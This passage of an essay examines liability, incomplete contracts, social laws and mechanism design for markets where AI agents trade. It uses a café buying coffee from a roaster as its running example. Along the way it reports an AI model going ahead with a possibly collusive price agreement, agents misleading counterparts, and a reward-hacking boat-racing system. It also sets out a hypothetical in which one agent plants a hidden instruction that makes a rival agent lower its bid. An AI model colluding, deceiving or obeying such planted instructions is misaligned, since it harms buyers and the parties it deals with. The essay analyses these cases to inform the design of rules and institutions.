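The café also has a contract with its agent's supplier, and may have had less say in it. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the biggest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. The developer can reasonably argue that it doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to order coffee or to run a hospital, and that the customer decides how much the agent may spend. But the café can't inspect or repair the model, so the term makes the party least able to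 fix the model's flaws pay for them. A small café has little chance of changing that term.

Dickinson Wright, a law firm, describes the law and the fine print as moving in opposite directions, because Congress is considering making developers liable while this developer's terms shift responsibility to its customers. Such a law and these terms can coexist. The terms determine how the developer and the café share a loss, but a café customer who falls ill never accepted them, so they do not remove any claim the law gives her against the developer. The developer might pay her and then try to recover the money from the café.

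### Why the parties can't waive the customers' claims

Suppose the roaster can test each order for mould for 50 dollars. The test cuts the chance that the beans cause customers 10,000 dollars of harm from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so it prevents 150 dollars of harm on average.

A roaster that must pay for harm to customers will run the test, because spending 50 dollars saves it 150. But if the café and the roaster could agree that neither owed the customers anything, they would skip the test and save 50 dollars, and the customers would lose 150. Both firms would gain from such an agreement, so liability works here only if they cannot waive it.

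An opponent of mandatory liability could reply that some customers would knowingly accept the risk in exchange for cheaper coffee, and that the rule would deny them this bargain. But a customer would have to know that the roaster skips the test, and even the café's owner may not know that if her agent picked the roaster. Other outsiders, such as a pedestrian hit by the delivery van, are never offered a discount.

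Even liability that the parties can't waive may be too weak if the roaster has little money. The table compares a roaster that could pay the full $10,000 with one that has only $1,000 and would go bankrupt after paying it.

| Average cost per order | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to customers | 200 | 50 |
| Cost to a roaster that can pay in full | 200 | 100 |
| Cost to a roaster with 1,000 dollars | 20 | 55 |

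The right-hand column includes the 50-dollar cost of the test for both roasters. Testing would cut the poorer roaster's expected payments by only 15 dollars, so it skips the test, even though testing would save its customers 150 dollars. The test would pay for itself only if the roaster had assets of at least 3,333 dollars. The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A person is judgment-proof if he owns too little to pay what a court orders.

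Compulsory insurance can restore the roaster's reason to test. An insurer that covers the full 10,000 dollars has to charge about 200 dollars an order if the roaster doesn't test and 50 if it does, so the roaster saves 150 dollars in premiums by spending 50 on the test. This works only if the insurer can check that the roaster tests. Another remedy is to let the customers claim from the café as well. If the café has to pay the 9,000 dollars that the roaster can't, the test saves the café an average of 135 dollars an order, so the café gains by paying the roaster 50 to do it.

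### The law as it stands

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, whether or not it was careless, and no contract term can limit or exclude that liability towards the injured person. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive it replaces has banned such exclusion clauses since 1985, but the new text explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

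The directive leaves the firms some freedom to decide among themselves who bears a loss. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product, for example, can agree not to recover its losses from that company. The directive covers only harm to individuals through death, injury or damage to private property or data, so a café whose agent pays 400 dollars too much for coffee has to rely on its contracts.

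Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule comes from a bill known as AB 316. In Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm (2025), the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, presents it as a simple safeguard that will last as the technology changes. The law firm Baker Botts writes that the rule applies from 1 January 2026 and that some AI developers had tried this defence, but it also calls the prohibition narrow.

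The Californian rule is narrow because it creates no new right to compensation. A sick customer still has to prove her case, and the defendant may still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it. Under UNCITRAL's similar Article 10, a party that breaks a law or a contract can't escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would penalise people and companies rather than agents, despite the headline of MeriTalk's article, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack. The bill would also extend existing hacking law to operators who knowingly run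 an agent that "recklessly" causes damage.

That wording leaves some doubt about whose recklessness matters. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley himself says that users would be liable if they deploy an agent recklessly. He predicted that developers would train their agents more carefully if they knew they would have to pay, the same reasoning as in the mould example.

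The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright wrote about it, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. Even if it passes, it would cover only hacking. It could help the café if the roaster's agent broke into the café's systems, but it wouldn't help the café's customers if the beans were mouldy.

### When nobody chose the combination

So far only two firms have handled the beans. Now suppose the roaster's agent hires a warehouse through the warehouse's agent, which hires a haulier through a third agent. The warehouse keeps the beans two days longer than usual because it has space, and the haulier takes a slow route to save fuel. The beans would have survived either delay alone, but both together make them go mouldy. Every agent followed its instructions, and no human chose this combination of firms or knew about it.

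A customer who sues for negligence must generally show that someone owed her a duty, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused her injury. Each firm can reply that its own delay was harmless. The Californian rule stops them from blaming their software, but they can still blame one another. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the statute lets defendants present evidence of other people's comparative fault. Kate Keith's *Panel* (2026), a report on a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, describes similar difficulties when several parties have modified an open-source model or when nobody intended what an agent did.

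Each firm will also argue that it could not have foreseen the other's delay. The majority's reasoning in *Quoine* suggests an answer, although the case was about mistakes in contracts rather than injuries. The majority reasoned that a programmer had to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular mistake. Similarly, a warehouse that sends an agent to hire strangers can foresee that some hauliers will be slow, even if it can't foresee which haulier the agent will find.

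The rule for sharing liability then affects how much the customers recover. Suppose a court finds the warehouse and the haulier equally at fault for the customers' loss of 10,000 dollars, but the haulier has only 1,000. If each firm owes only its own share, the customers receive 6,000. Under joint and several liability, they can claim the full amount from either firm, so the warehouse pays 9,000 and the customers recover everything. The European directive uses joint and several liability. In California, negligent defendants are jointly liable for losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering.

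Joint liability is hard on the warehouse, which pays for a delay that was partly someone else's fault. But it also gives the warehouse a reason to check the hauliers its agent may hire, which the customers could never do. The warehouse may then refuse to deal with small firms, including careful ones, unless they carry insurance.

Contracts can also pass a loss along the chain. The customers claim from the café, the café from the roaster, the roaster from the warehouse and the warehouse from the haulier. But the loss stops at the first firm that can't recover it, which may be the firm that had the least control over what went wrong. The next firm might be bankrupt or have excluded its liability. If a flaw in the café's agent contributed to the harm, the developer's terms may also stop the café from passing on that part of the loss.

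### Someone who will still be there

The customers would gain little from a rule that punished the haulier's agent. As Ye and Tan noted, such an agent usually doesn't outlive its task, and it has no money of its own to pay a fine. Punishing it also wouldn't change how the next agent behaves unless somebody used the case to retrain the model or rewrite the instructions. The haulier can do that, and it has a reason to if it must pay the fine itself. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, said at the panel Keith covered that lawyers will pursue the company rather than the model.

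In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. An agent with its own fund could pay a victim quickly, without years of argument about which firm in a chain was at fault. But by the mould test, if the fund holds 1,000 dollars and nobody else is liable, even a rich owner has as little reason to take precautions as the poor roaster had. People already use thinly funded companies to limit their liability in this way. Insurance for the full harm would solve the problem, but the owner would pay the premiums, so responsibility would again fall on a lasting firm.

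That firm also has to be findable. In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal agency to develop standards for identifying and monitoring agents on computer networks. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Gottheimer compares these agents to cars with no licence plates or insurance. His bill is for organisations that don't know which agents are running on their own systems, but traders have a similar problem with the agents they meet in a market. The café could check whose agent it is dealing with if the agent carried a digitally signed mandate, which some developers have proposed as a standard. If the company named on the mandate has only 1,000 dollars in the bank, the café will also want proof of insurance.

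## Can the norms be written down in advance?

A marketplace could require every firm to prove its identity and carry insurance before its agent may trade. The operator could also ban cartels and hidden instructions, and define "delivered". These rules would settle every case the operator foresaw, but it may not have foreseen problems such as a roasting machine breaking down on a Sunday night.

### Why contracts and reward functions have gaps

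A complete contract specifies what each party must do and what it gets in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare it to a reward function, which assigns a value to each action an AI system can take in each situation. The designer wants these values to match what people care about, but usually succeeds only for the situations she had in mind. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling round the same targets, and it never finished the race.

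Contracts have gaps for several reasons, most of which also apply to reward functions. Nobody can think of everything, and at some point another clause isn't worth the effort of working it out. Some things matter but no court could check them, such as how carefully the roaster sorted the beans. Similarly, a designer may know what she wants but have no method for training a system to do it. The parties may also sensibly leave a gap and plan to renegotiate once they know more, just as a designer may release a system and revise its rewards later.

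A party may also leave a gap on purpose. If the roaster knows its machine is about to fail, it won't propose a clause about breakdowns, because that would reveal the problem.

Filling only the gaps that are easy to fill can do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued in 1991 that paying teachers a fixed salary may be better than rewarding them for test scores. A bonus for scores draws effort away from things harder to measure, such as creative thinking. Likewise, a marketplace that fines agents for false statements but can't detect misleading true ones may get more of the misleading ones.

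### The robot and the vase

Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone puts it to work with a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over because its reward depends only on boxes. A person doing the same job would walk around the vase, even if her contract paid her per box and didn't mention vases.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the institutions around her contract. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. She can therefore work out that the contract has an implied term against breaking things, and her employer can count on her to do so. Courts and customs in effect fill in what the two of them left out of the contract.

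Giving the robot a rule against breaking things would not be enough, because how much the vase matters depends on the circumstances. The worker may have a deadline that she can meet only by knocking it over. The boxes may contain equipment for badly injured patients, in which case the vase would be unimportant. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that building a community's norms into an AI system is "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract".

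One proposal is to build systems that can predict what the people around them would condemn, and that treat this condemnation as a reason against an action. This differs from learning what one person wants. A café owner may not mind if her agent lies to suppliers, but other traders will.

Language models have made the prediction easier since the paper came out in 2018. A model trained on human writing can usually tell that it shouldn't knock over a vase, but it may not give that knowledge enough weight. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised that its price agreement might be collusion, and went ahead because it found no rule against it. Written norms can still be useful despite the vase example, because some need few exceptions. A ban on breaking into a counterpart's computer needs far fewer than a ban on breaking things.

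### Contracts that specify only payoffs

Some economists doubt that unforeseen events have to cause trouble. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that parties who can't describe what will happen may still be able to foresee what it could be worth to them. Those parties could then write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

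In a simple example of my own, the café and the roaster want to arrange a Christmas blend in January, but they can't describe it because nobody has harvested the beans. They know that the best blend will be worth 1,000 dollars to the café and cost the roaster 600, and they want to share the gain of 400 equally. So the roaster pays the café 200 dollars in January for the right to offer it one blend at one price in December, which the café can only accept or refuse. The roaster does best by choosing the blend with the largest gain and asking just under 1,000 dollars for it. After deducting its January payment, the roaster gains almost 200 dollars, and the café gains slightly more than 200.

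Maskin and Tirole solve a harder problem, in which both sides also make investments that no court can verify. They show that being unable to describe the future need not cost the parties anything, under these assumptions:

- The parties can foresee their possible payoffs and agree on how likely each one is.
- Both learn the relevant facts afterwards. The roaster, for instance, must know in December what each blend is worth to the café.
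- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate. Otherwise the café could refuse to pay 999 dollars and wait for a better offer. If they can't commit, the result still holds provided that they are at least slightly averse to risk.
- The best contract is "welfare-neutral", meaning that facts with no effect on the parties' preferences don't change how well off each of them ends up.

The last condition fails in some ordinary cases. An employer who can't see how hard an employee works may pay her more when profits are high, because high profits are a sign of effort. Her pay has to depend on profits even though profits don't change what either of them wants.

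In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), Maskin restated the result for risk-averse parties who may renegotiate. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied to the original paper in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to make the idea of incomplete contracts rigorous. In *Unforeseen Contingencies* (2002), Nabil Al-Najjar, Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli describe two parties who want to insure each other. The parties can calculate their expected payoffs, but they cannot write a contract that comes close to describing the events that matter.

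Maskin and Tirole accept that drafting costs matter in practice, and mainly challenge the reasoning in economic models. A textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku adds that nobody observes such mechanisms in the real economy. It describes Hart's later explanation for simple contracts, that a seller who feels cheated by a price may deliberately supply worse goods. These mechanisms might work better with software than with people, since an owner can program an agent to reject any second offer.

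Even then, the result covers only the parties' payoffs. A contract that gives each firm its 200 dollars has worked as planned even if the Christmas blend makes the café's customers ill. And the firms still need someone to enforce the mechanism.

### Traffic laws for robots

Computer scientists have tried writing norms in advance for much simpler worlds. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered robots that share a building. Stanford was planning a building with about 100 robots, which members of a department would program separately instead of one person programming them all. If every robot keeps to the right, there are no head-on collisions. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a restriction a social law. Each programmer obeys it and can assume that the others do too. Without the law, the robots could negotiate whenever two were about to collide,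 but they might have to do so at every step.

They tested the idea on a square grid. If the robots can't sense one another, one safe law makes them all move constantly along a single winding loop through every square. No robots collide and all eventually arrive, but on a grid of 100 by 100 squares a robot would need 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it. If the robots can sense their immediate neighbours, a better law divides the grid into blocks separated by one-way roads, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and adds rules for moving inside a block. Robots can then plan routes close to the best possible.

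A law needs to do more than prevent harm, since a ban on all movement would prevent collisions but also keep agents from achieving their goals. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) call a law useful if its restrictions enable the agents to achieve their goals, and minimal if it does this while restricting them as little as possible. A minimal law leaves agents the most freedom to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

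Finding a useful law can be very hard. If a law can allow or forbid each of three actions in each of ten situations, there are 2³⁰ possible laws, about a billion, and every further situation multiplies that number by eight. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem of finding a useful law is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identified conditions under which a fast method exists. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out writing good laws by hand, as they did for the grid.

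A more basic problem is that the designer can't compute a social law without a list of what the agents can do and which goals they may have. In a market where agents bargain in free text, nobody could list everything a café and a roaster might say to each other.

The theory also assumes that agents will obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that agents with different designers may find some laws irrational to follow. This matters little for a convention such as keeping right, but a lot for a ban on hacking. A law can also be "useful" in the theory's sense without being good for everyone. For example, a law that fixed the price of coffee at 7 dollars would help two coffee stalls achieve their goal of making a profit, at their customers' expense.

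### Rules and standards

"Leave the sacks inside the back door" is a rule, while "deliver with reasonable care" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is timing, because someone works out a rule's content before people act, while a judge works out a standard's content afterwards. A rule needn't be crude, since whoever writes it could in principle consider everything a judge would, but they have to do that work even for cases that may never arise.

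Suppose a marketplace spends 20,000 dollars to study deliveries and write a good rule, then 5 dollars to apply it to each dispute. A standard would cost 2,000 dollars to write but 50 dollars to apply to each dispute, because a judge must look into the circumstances. Over *N* disputes, the rule is cheaper if 20,000 + 5*N* is less than 2,000 + 50*N*, which means more than 400 disputes.

It is therefore better to settle a norm's content beforehand when similar cases come up often, and to leave it to a judge when they are rare or varied. The choice also affects the people who have to obey the norm, since looking up a rule is usually easier than predicting a judge's decision. That favours rules for agents that make thousands of deals. But if a language model could judge disputes for 6 dollars each, the rule would be cheaper only above 18,000 disputes. A judge's published decisions can also turn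 a standard into something like a rule for later cases.

Another argument for standards comes from how optimisers behave. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, point out that anything that maximises a reward under explicit limits tends to end up at one of those limits. In the simplest problems, where the reward and limits are all linear, there is always a best solution at a corner of the permitted region. As a test for companies, they suggest that if repealing a law would make a firm more money, the firm was already at the edge of what the law allowed.

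A roaster that cares only about profit may sell beans just below a marketplace's limit for mould. This is harmless if the limit is safe, but if it is slightly too high, those beans will be allowed but unsafe. LaCroix and Bengio therefore prefer broad principles that people interpret. An optimiser may also learn what a judge will allow, however, so such principles help most when the judge can respond to new tricks.

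Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, also favours standards, because they let people extend a shared understanding to situations that nobody foresaw. He proposes that AI systems learn this skill from the texts and decisions that legal systems produce. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, are less confident about principles stated in plain text, and warn that vague ones fail in new contexts and then need constant patching. Their example is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. A standard also needs somebody to apply it. In the market game that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran, a written ban on collusion had almost no effect until a program enforced it.

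### Contracts in code and contracts in words

The board-game experiment by Wyse and colleagues compares precise terms with loose ones. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, has 80 boards. Each player can reach the goal alone on 20 of them, neither can on another 20, and only one can on the remaining 40. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models.

The agents could write a contract about who paid for which squares, either as a code file that the game executed or in words that a judge model interpreted. They could also use code to write a contract about points.

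The table compares play under the two kinds of contract about squares with play where the agents could only make promises. Joint reward is the players' combined score as a share of the highest possible total.

| | No contract | Contract in words | Contract in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward, all boards | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Both players finish, boards where each needs the other | 61% | 46% | 79% |

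Contracts about points raised the joint reward to only 0.78. Contracts in code were especially helpful when one player was unreliable. When GPT-4.1 moved first on boards where each player needed the other, Qwen-3-30B broke all 31 promises that GPT-4.1 asked it to keep, and GPT-4.1 scored nothing. With a contract in code, GPT-4.1 averaged 54 points.

Surprisingly, contracts in words did worse than no contract. The agents seem to have treated an incomplete contract as if it were complete. The two players needed four chips from each other in all, but contracts in words and in code both covered only about 2.6 squares per game, so the players usually had to trade again later. Agents with contracts in words agreed to half as many of these later trades as agents with contracts in code. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per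 cent for contracts in code. Errors by the judge don't seem to explain the result, since it was wrong about only three of the 1,155 moves it approved, although this check leaves out moves it may have wrongly refused.

These were single games, mostly between copies of the same model, and the researchers ran each board only once for every model except GPT-4.1. They told the agents to be selfish and showed each one the other's best route. The models are well behind the best of 2026. More importantly, nothing unforeseen could happen, because both players saw the whole board from the start. In principle, they could have written a complete contract. Wyse and colleagues suspect that code would do worse in a less predictable setting.

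The researchers also decided what a contract could contain, besides choosing the judge and the penalty. Each entry in the file about squares named a square, a giver, a receiver and a colour, so an agent couldn't use the file to promise help wherever its partner got stuck. No contract could harm an outsider, because the game had no outsiders. The experiment supports writing terms in code once somebody has decided which terms are possible, but that decision is a large part of what a marketplace would have to work out.

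### What the parties would have agreed to

A judge who finds a gap in a contract can ask how the parties would have filled it. Sydney Levine and colleagues propose in *When Rules Are Over-Ruled* (2024) that people do something similar when they decide whether it is acceptable to break a rule. They imagine what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain, a process called virtual bargaining. In the experiments the researchers report, virtual bargaining explains some judgments better than following rules or adding up consequences does. Edelman and colleagues list models of this general kind among the alternatives to plain written principles for AI systems, but describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

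Virtual bargaining could handle the machine that breaks down on Sunday night. Suppose the roaster can either deliver on Monday by buying beans from a competitor for an extra 200 dollars, or deliver on Wednesday, which would cost the café 60 dollars in lost sales. If the two could talk, they would agree on Wednesday delivery. No one had to foresee the breakdown, and a language model could work through such a bargain in seconds.

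How much the roaster should pay for the delay is harder to say. If the café has a right to its beans on Monday, the roaster would pay between 60 and 200 dollars to be let off, or 130 if they split the gain evenly. If a breakdown excuses the roaster, it would pay nothing, and the café wouldn't pay the 200 dollars it would take to get the beans on time. The judge therefore can't work out the imagined bargain without knowing what each side is entitled to if they don't agree, and has to get that from outside the bargain.

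The baseline must also exclude illegitimate means. If the judge imagined the roaster bargaining with its threat to do $300 of damage, the price of the large coffee order would be $950 instead of $800.

Even with a good baseline, it may not be best to fill a gap with what the parties would have chosen. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft. The English court held that the carrier didn't owe the lost profits, because it couldn't have been expected to foresee them. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that such a rule can be useful even if most parties would have agreed to something else, because it gives a customer with an unusual amount at stake a reason to tell the carrier. Agents might have less reason to reveal what they know if they expected a judge to imagine a fair bargain for them.

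The result also depends on who takes part in the imagined bargain. If the café and the roaster bargained alone and neither had to pay for the harm, they would skip the test for mould, but the customers would insist on testing. A judge can include the customers, but somebody must first decide that they have a say in a contract they never signed.

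## What can mechanism design supply, and what must it assume?

An operator may not need to foresee every case if she can choose rules under which purely self-interested agents do what she wants. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for such rules. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory because the designer starts with a goal and then asks whether any institution could achieve it.

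The main obstacle is private information, which one participant has and the others lack. A roaster may want to sell a batch of coffee to whoever values it most, but only the café knows what the batch is worth to it, and it may gain by understating that value. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, therefore defined a mechanism as the messages that participants may send and a rule that turns them into an outcome. Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007) quotes the prize committee, which compared a mechanism to a machine that processes these messages, whether they are true or false.

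Designers usually want a mechanism to be incentive-compatible and individually rational. It is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting the truth when the others do too. It is individually rational if nobody expects to do worse by taking part than by staying away, so participation can be voluntary.

### An auction that rewards honesty

Suppose the lot is worth 1,000 dollars to the café and 900 to a hotel. In a second-price auction, each sends the roaster a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins but pays only the other's bid. If both bid honestly, the café wins, pays 900 dollars and gains 100.

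The table shows what the café would gain from three different bids, first if the hotel bids 900 and then if it bids 1,100.

| Café's bid | Hotel bids 900 | Hotel bids 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 850 | loses the lot, 0 | loses the lot, 0 |
| 1,000 (honest) | wins at 900, +100 | loses the lot, 0 |
| 1,200 | wins at 900, +100 | wins at 1,100, −100 |

If the café wins, it pays the hotel's bid, so its own bid affects only whether it wins. It therefore gains nothing by bidding below its true value, which could lose it a good deal, or above it, which could win it a bad one. Honest bidding is best whatever the hotel does, which is more than incentive compatibility requires. Mises Daily gives a similar example about a painting, in which neither bidder would ever regret writing down its true value.

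The coffee goes to the buyer who values it most, even though the roaster doesn't know what it is worth to either of them. The bidders don't need to trust each other, and nobody has to judge whether a bid is sincere.

### A move outside the model

Now suppose the café's agent sends the hotel's agent a message before the auction, with a hidden instruction to bid $700. The hotel's agent obeys. The café bids its true value of $1,000, wins, and pays $700 instead of $900.

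The auction is still incentive-compatible. The café could not have done better than bidding 1,000 against a bid of 700, and the hotel would have lost even with an honest bid of 900. The proof compares each bid only with other bids the same agent could have made. The hidden instruction wasn't a bid, so the café broke no incentive condition, yet the roaster received 200 dollars less. The café could also have got the same price without the hidden instruction by paying the hotel 100 dollars to bid low.

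Hurwicz knew about this problem. In an interview with Twin Cities Business when he was 90, he contrasted the game in which people use only legal moves with the "true game", in which some of their moves bring illegal gains. He thought that whoever writes the rules should expect the players to try to cheat.

An operator could follow this advice by letting bidders communicate only through her platform. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that sits between agents and checks each message before passing it on. For example, it blocks a bid from reaching a rival before the auction closes. But Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that the program can't detect manipulation in ordinary language if the message fits the required format. It also can't see messages that agents exchange elsewhere.

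### One buyer and one seller

In the auction, the hotel's bid gives the café a price it can't influence. When the café bargains with the roaster alone, no third party provides one. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this can make some waste unavoidable.

They assume that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, and that each side knows its own figure but only the likely range of the other's. The two ranges overlap, and any figure within them is possible. Under these conditions, no mechanism can do all of the following:

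- make honest reporting each side's best choice;
- leave each side willing to take part once it knows its own figure;
- bring about a trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller, and only then;
- manage without money from outside.

The theorem covers haggling as well as formal reports because of the revelation principle. Suppose a café that values coffee at 700 dollars would do best to offer 550 in some bargaining game. A broker could build a machine that takes the café's reported value and makes the offer that would be best for a café with that value. The café would have no reason to lie, since reporting 700 already leads to the 550-dollar offer it would have chosen itself. Every bargaining game therefore has an equivalent mechanism in which the parties report honestly and the outcomes are the same, so a limit on mechanisms with honest reports applies to all bargaining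 games.

A scheme that makes honesty safe shows where the money goes. The café pays whatever cost the roaster reports, so it cannot lower its price by understating its own value. The roaster receives whatever value the café reports, so it cannot raise its price by overstating its own cost. If the café's value is $1,000 and the roaster's cost is $600, the café pays $600 and the roaster receives $1,000, so someone else has to supply the missing $400. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no cleverer scheme removes the need for a subsidy.

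In their standard example, the cost *c* and the value *v* are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 1,000 dollars. The smallest subsidy that makes fully efficient trade possible then averages 1/6, or about 167 dollars, per meeting. This equals the average value that efficient trade creates.

Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism trades only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least ¼, or 250 dollars. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple game that achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for ⅔*c* + ¼ and the buyer offers ⅔*v* + 1/12, so they trade only if *v* − *c* is at least ¼.

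A café with a value of 700 dollars would therefore offer 550, and a roaster with a cost of 500 would ask for about 583. They don't trade, although they could have shared a gain of 200 dollars. If the café's value were 800, it would offer about 617 and they would trade at 600.

The average gain is the sum of the differences *d* = *v* − *c* that are large enough for a trade, weighted by how likely each is. A positive difference of size *d* has density 1 − *d*, so the gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from ¼ to 1, which is 9/64. This is 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the possible gain of 1/6. The traders miss 44 per cent of the deals that would have benefited them, but those deals had the least to gain. Bluffing can prevent good trades, and the theorem adds that, under its assumptions, no change to the bargaining rules would save them all.

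### Ways around the theorem

The result depends on how uncertain the traders are. In an example from the same paper, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 works because both accept it exactly when they should trade. A fixed price also works if everyone knows that the buyer's value is always higher than the seller's cost.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that two traders can sometimes reach full efficiency if the amount they would pay for a good depends on their wealth, a possibility the original model excludes. It also cites work showing that inefficiency tends to vanish as the number of buyers and sellers grows. This is a good reason to bring agents together in one marketplace instead of leaving each pair to haggle.

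Another way is to make traders commit before they know their values. Suppose the café and the roaster each pay a marketplace 83 dollars in January, and the marketplace runs the subsidised scheme when they meet in December. Each expects to gain about 167 dollars from the scheme, so both join willingly. On average, their fees cover the subsidy. By December, however, the café may have learned that the coffee is worth only 300 dollars to it. It would then expect to gain just 45 dollars and would want its fee back. The marketplace can refuse only if the January agreement binds the café, and that requires a norm from outside the mechanism.

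### What a norm of honesty would add

If both agents told the truth as a matter of course, the operator could use a simple rule: whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, they trade at the midpoint between the two. The café with a value of 700 dollars and the roaster with a cost of 500 would trade at 600. Every worthwhile deal would happen, and nobody would have to pay a subsidy.

But splitting the difference gives both sides a reason to bluff, and the roaster can't distinguish a café that reports 510 dollars instead of 700 from one that really values the coffee at 510. So the norm would save the most money where breaking it is profitable and hard to detect. In the negotiation tests described earlier, informed agents often misled their counterparts, so there is little reason to assume that agents will follow the norm without being told to.

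An honesty norm has to bind owners as well as agents. If the café's limit is written in its agent's instructions, a marketplace could read them and reject any report that didn't match. But the café's owner would then have a reason to write 510 in the instructions, and her honest agent would pass on the false figure. There may be no record of what the coffee is really worth to an owner.

### Contracts that change the rewards

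Mechanisms can also attach payments to what agents do, instead of what they report. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) studies this for agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. If all of them accept, the transfers happen automatically; otherwise, they play the original game.

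Suppose a café and a bakery share a courtyard. Each business that sweeps it bears a cost of 30 dollars and brings both businesses 20 dollars each of extra trade. If both sweep, each gets 40 dollars of extra trade. Under the contract, a business that doesn't sweep pays the other 15 dollars, so if neither sweeps, the payments cancel out.

| Who sweeps | Café's gain without the contract | Café's gain with it |
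|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Only the café | −10 | 5 |
| Only the bakery | 20 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Without the contract, the café does better by not sweeping, whatever the bakery does, but with it each business does better by sweeping. The contract adds no money to the game and doesn't require either business to care about the other.

The researchers proved a general version of this result. If agents can observe everything that matters and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, each agent's plan is its best choice at every stage, including stages that the game never reaches. The agent that proposes the contract wants the total to be as large as possible because it can claim the increase for itself. In the courtyard, the café could add a fixed payment of 10 dollars from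 the bakery, which would leave the bakery no better or worse off for accepting. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the agents divide the gains fairly.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of the work, describes experiments with groups of two, four and eight agents. The experiments included the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the courtyard, and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Self-interested agents learned to cooperate when they could sign contracts. But the software carried out every transfer and agents could not break a contract, so the experiments left out most of what makes real contracts difficult.

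A contract also requires a way to detect when someone departs from the agreed plan. The bakery can see an unswept courtyard but can't see how carefully the roaster sorted its beans. Rinehart doubts that data logs or a model's explanation of its own actions would satisfy a court that needs proof of a breach. *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* extends formal contracts to language-model agents in the video game Minecraft and adds a mechanism for judging what the agents did.

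"Highest total reward" counts only the rewards of the agents in the game. The two coffee stalls that wanted to form a cartel could sign a contract under which a stall that charges less than 7 dollars pays the other 30 dollars. This would make undercutting unprofitable and raise their joint profit from 0 to 25 dollars a day. The theorem counts this as a success, although the buyers lose 37.5 dollars. If the buyers had an agent with a veto, it would reject the contract, because the stalls could offer at most 25 dollars in compensation. The same theorem can therefore support a cartel or its prevention, depending on which agents the designer includes.

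### How language models perform against the theory

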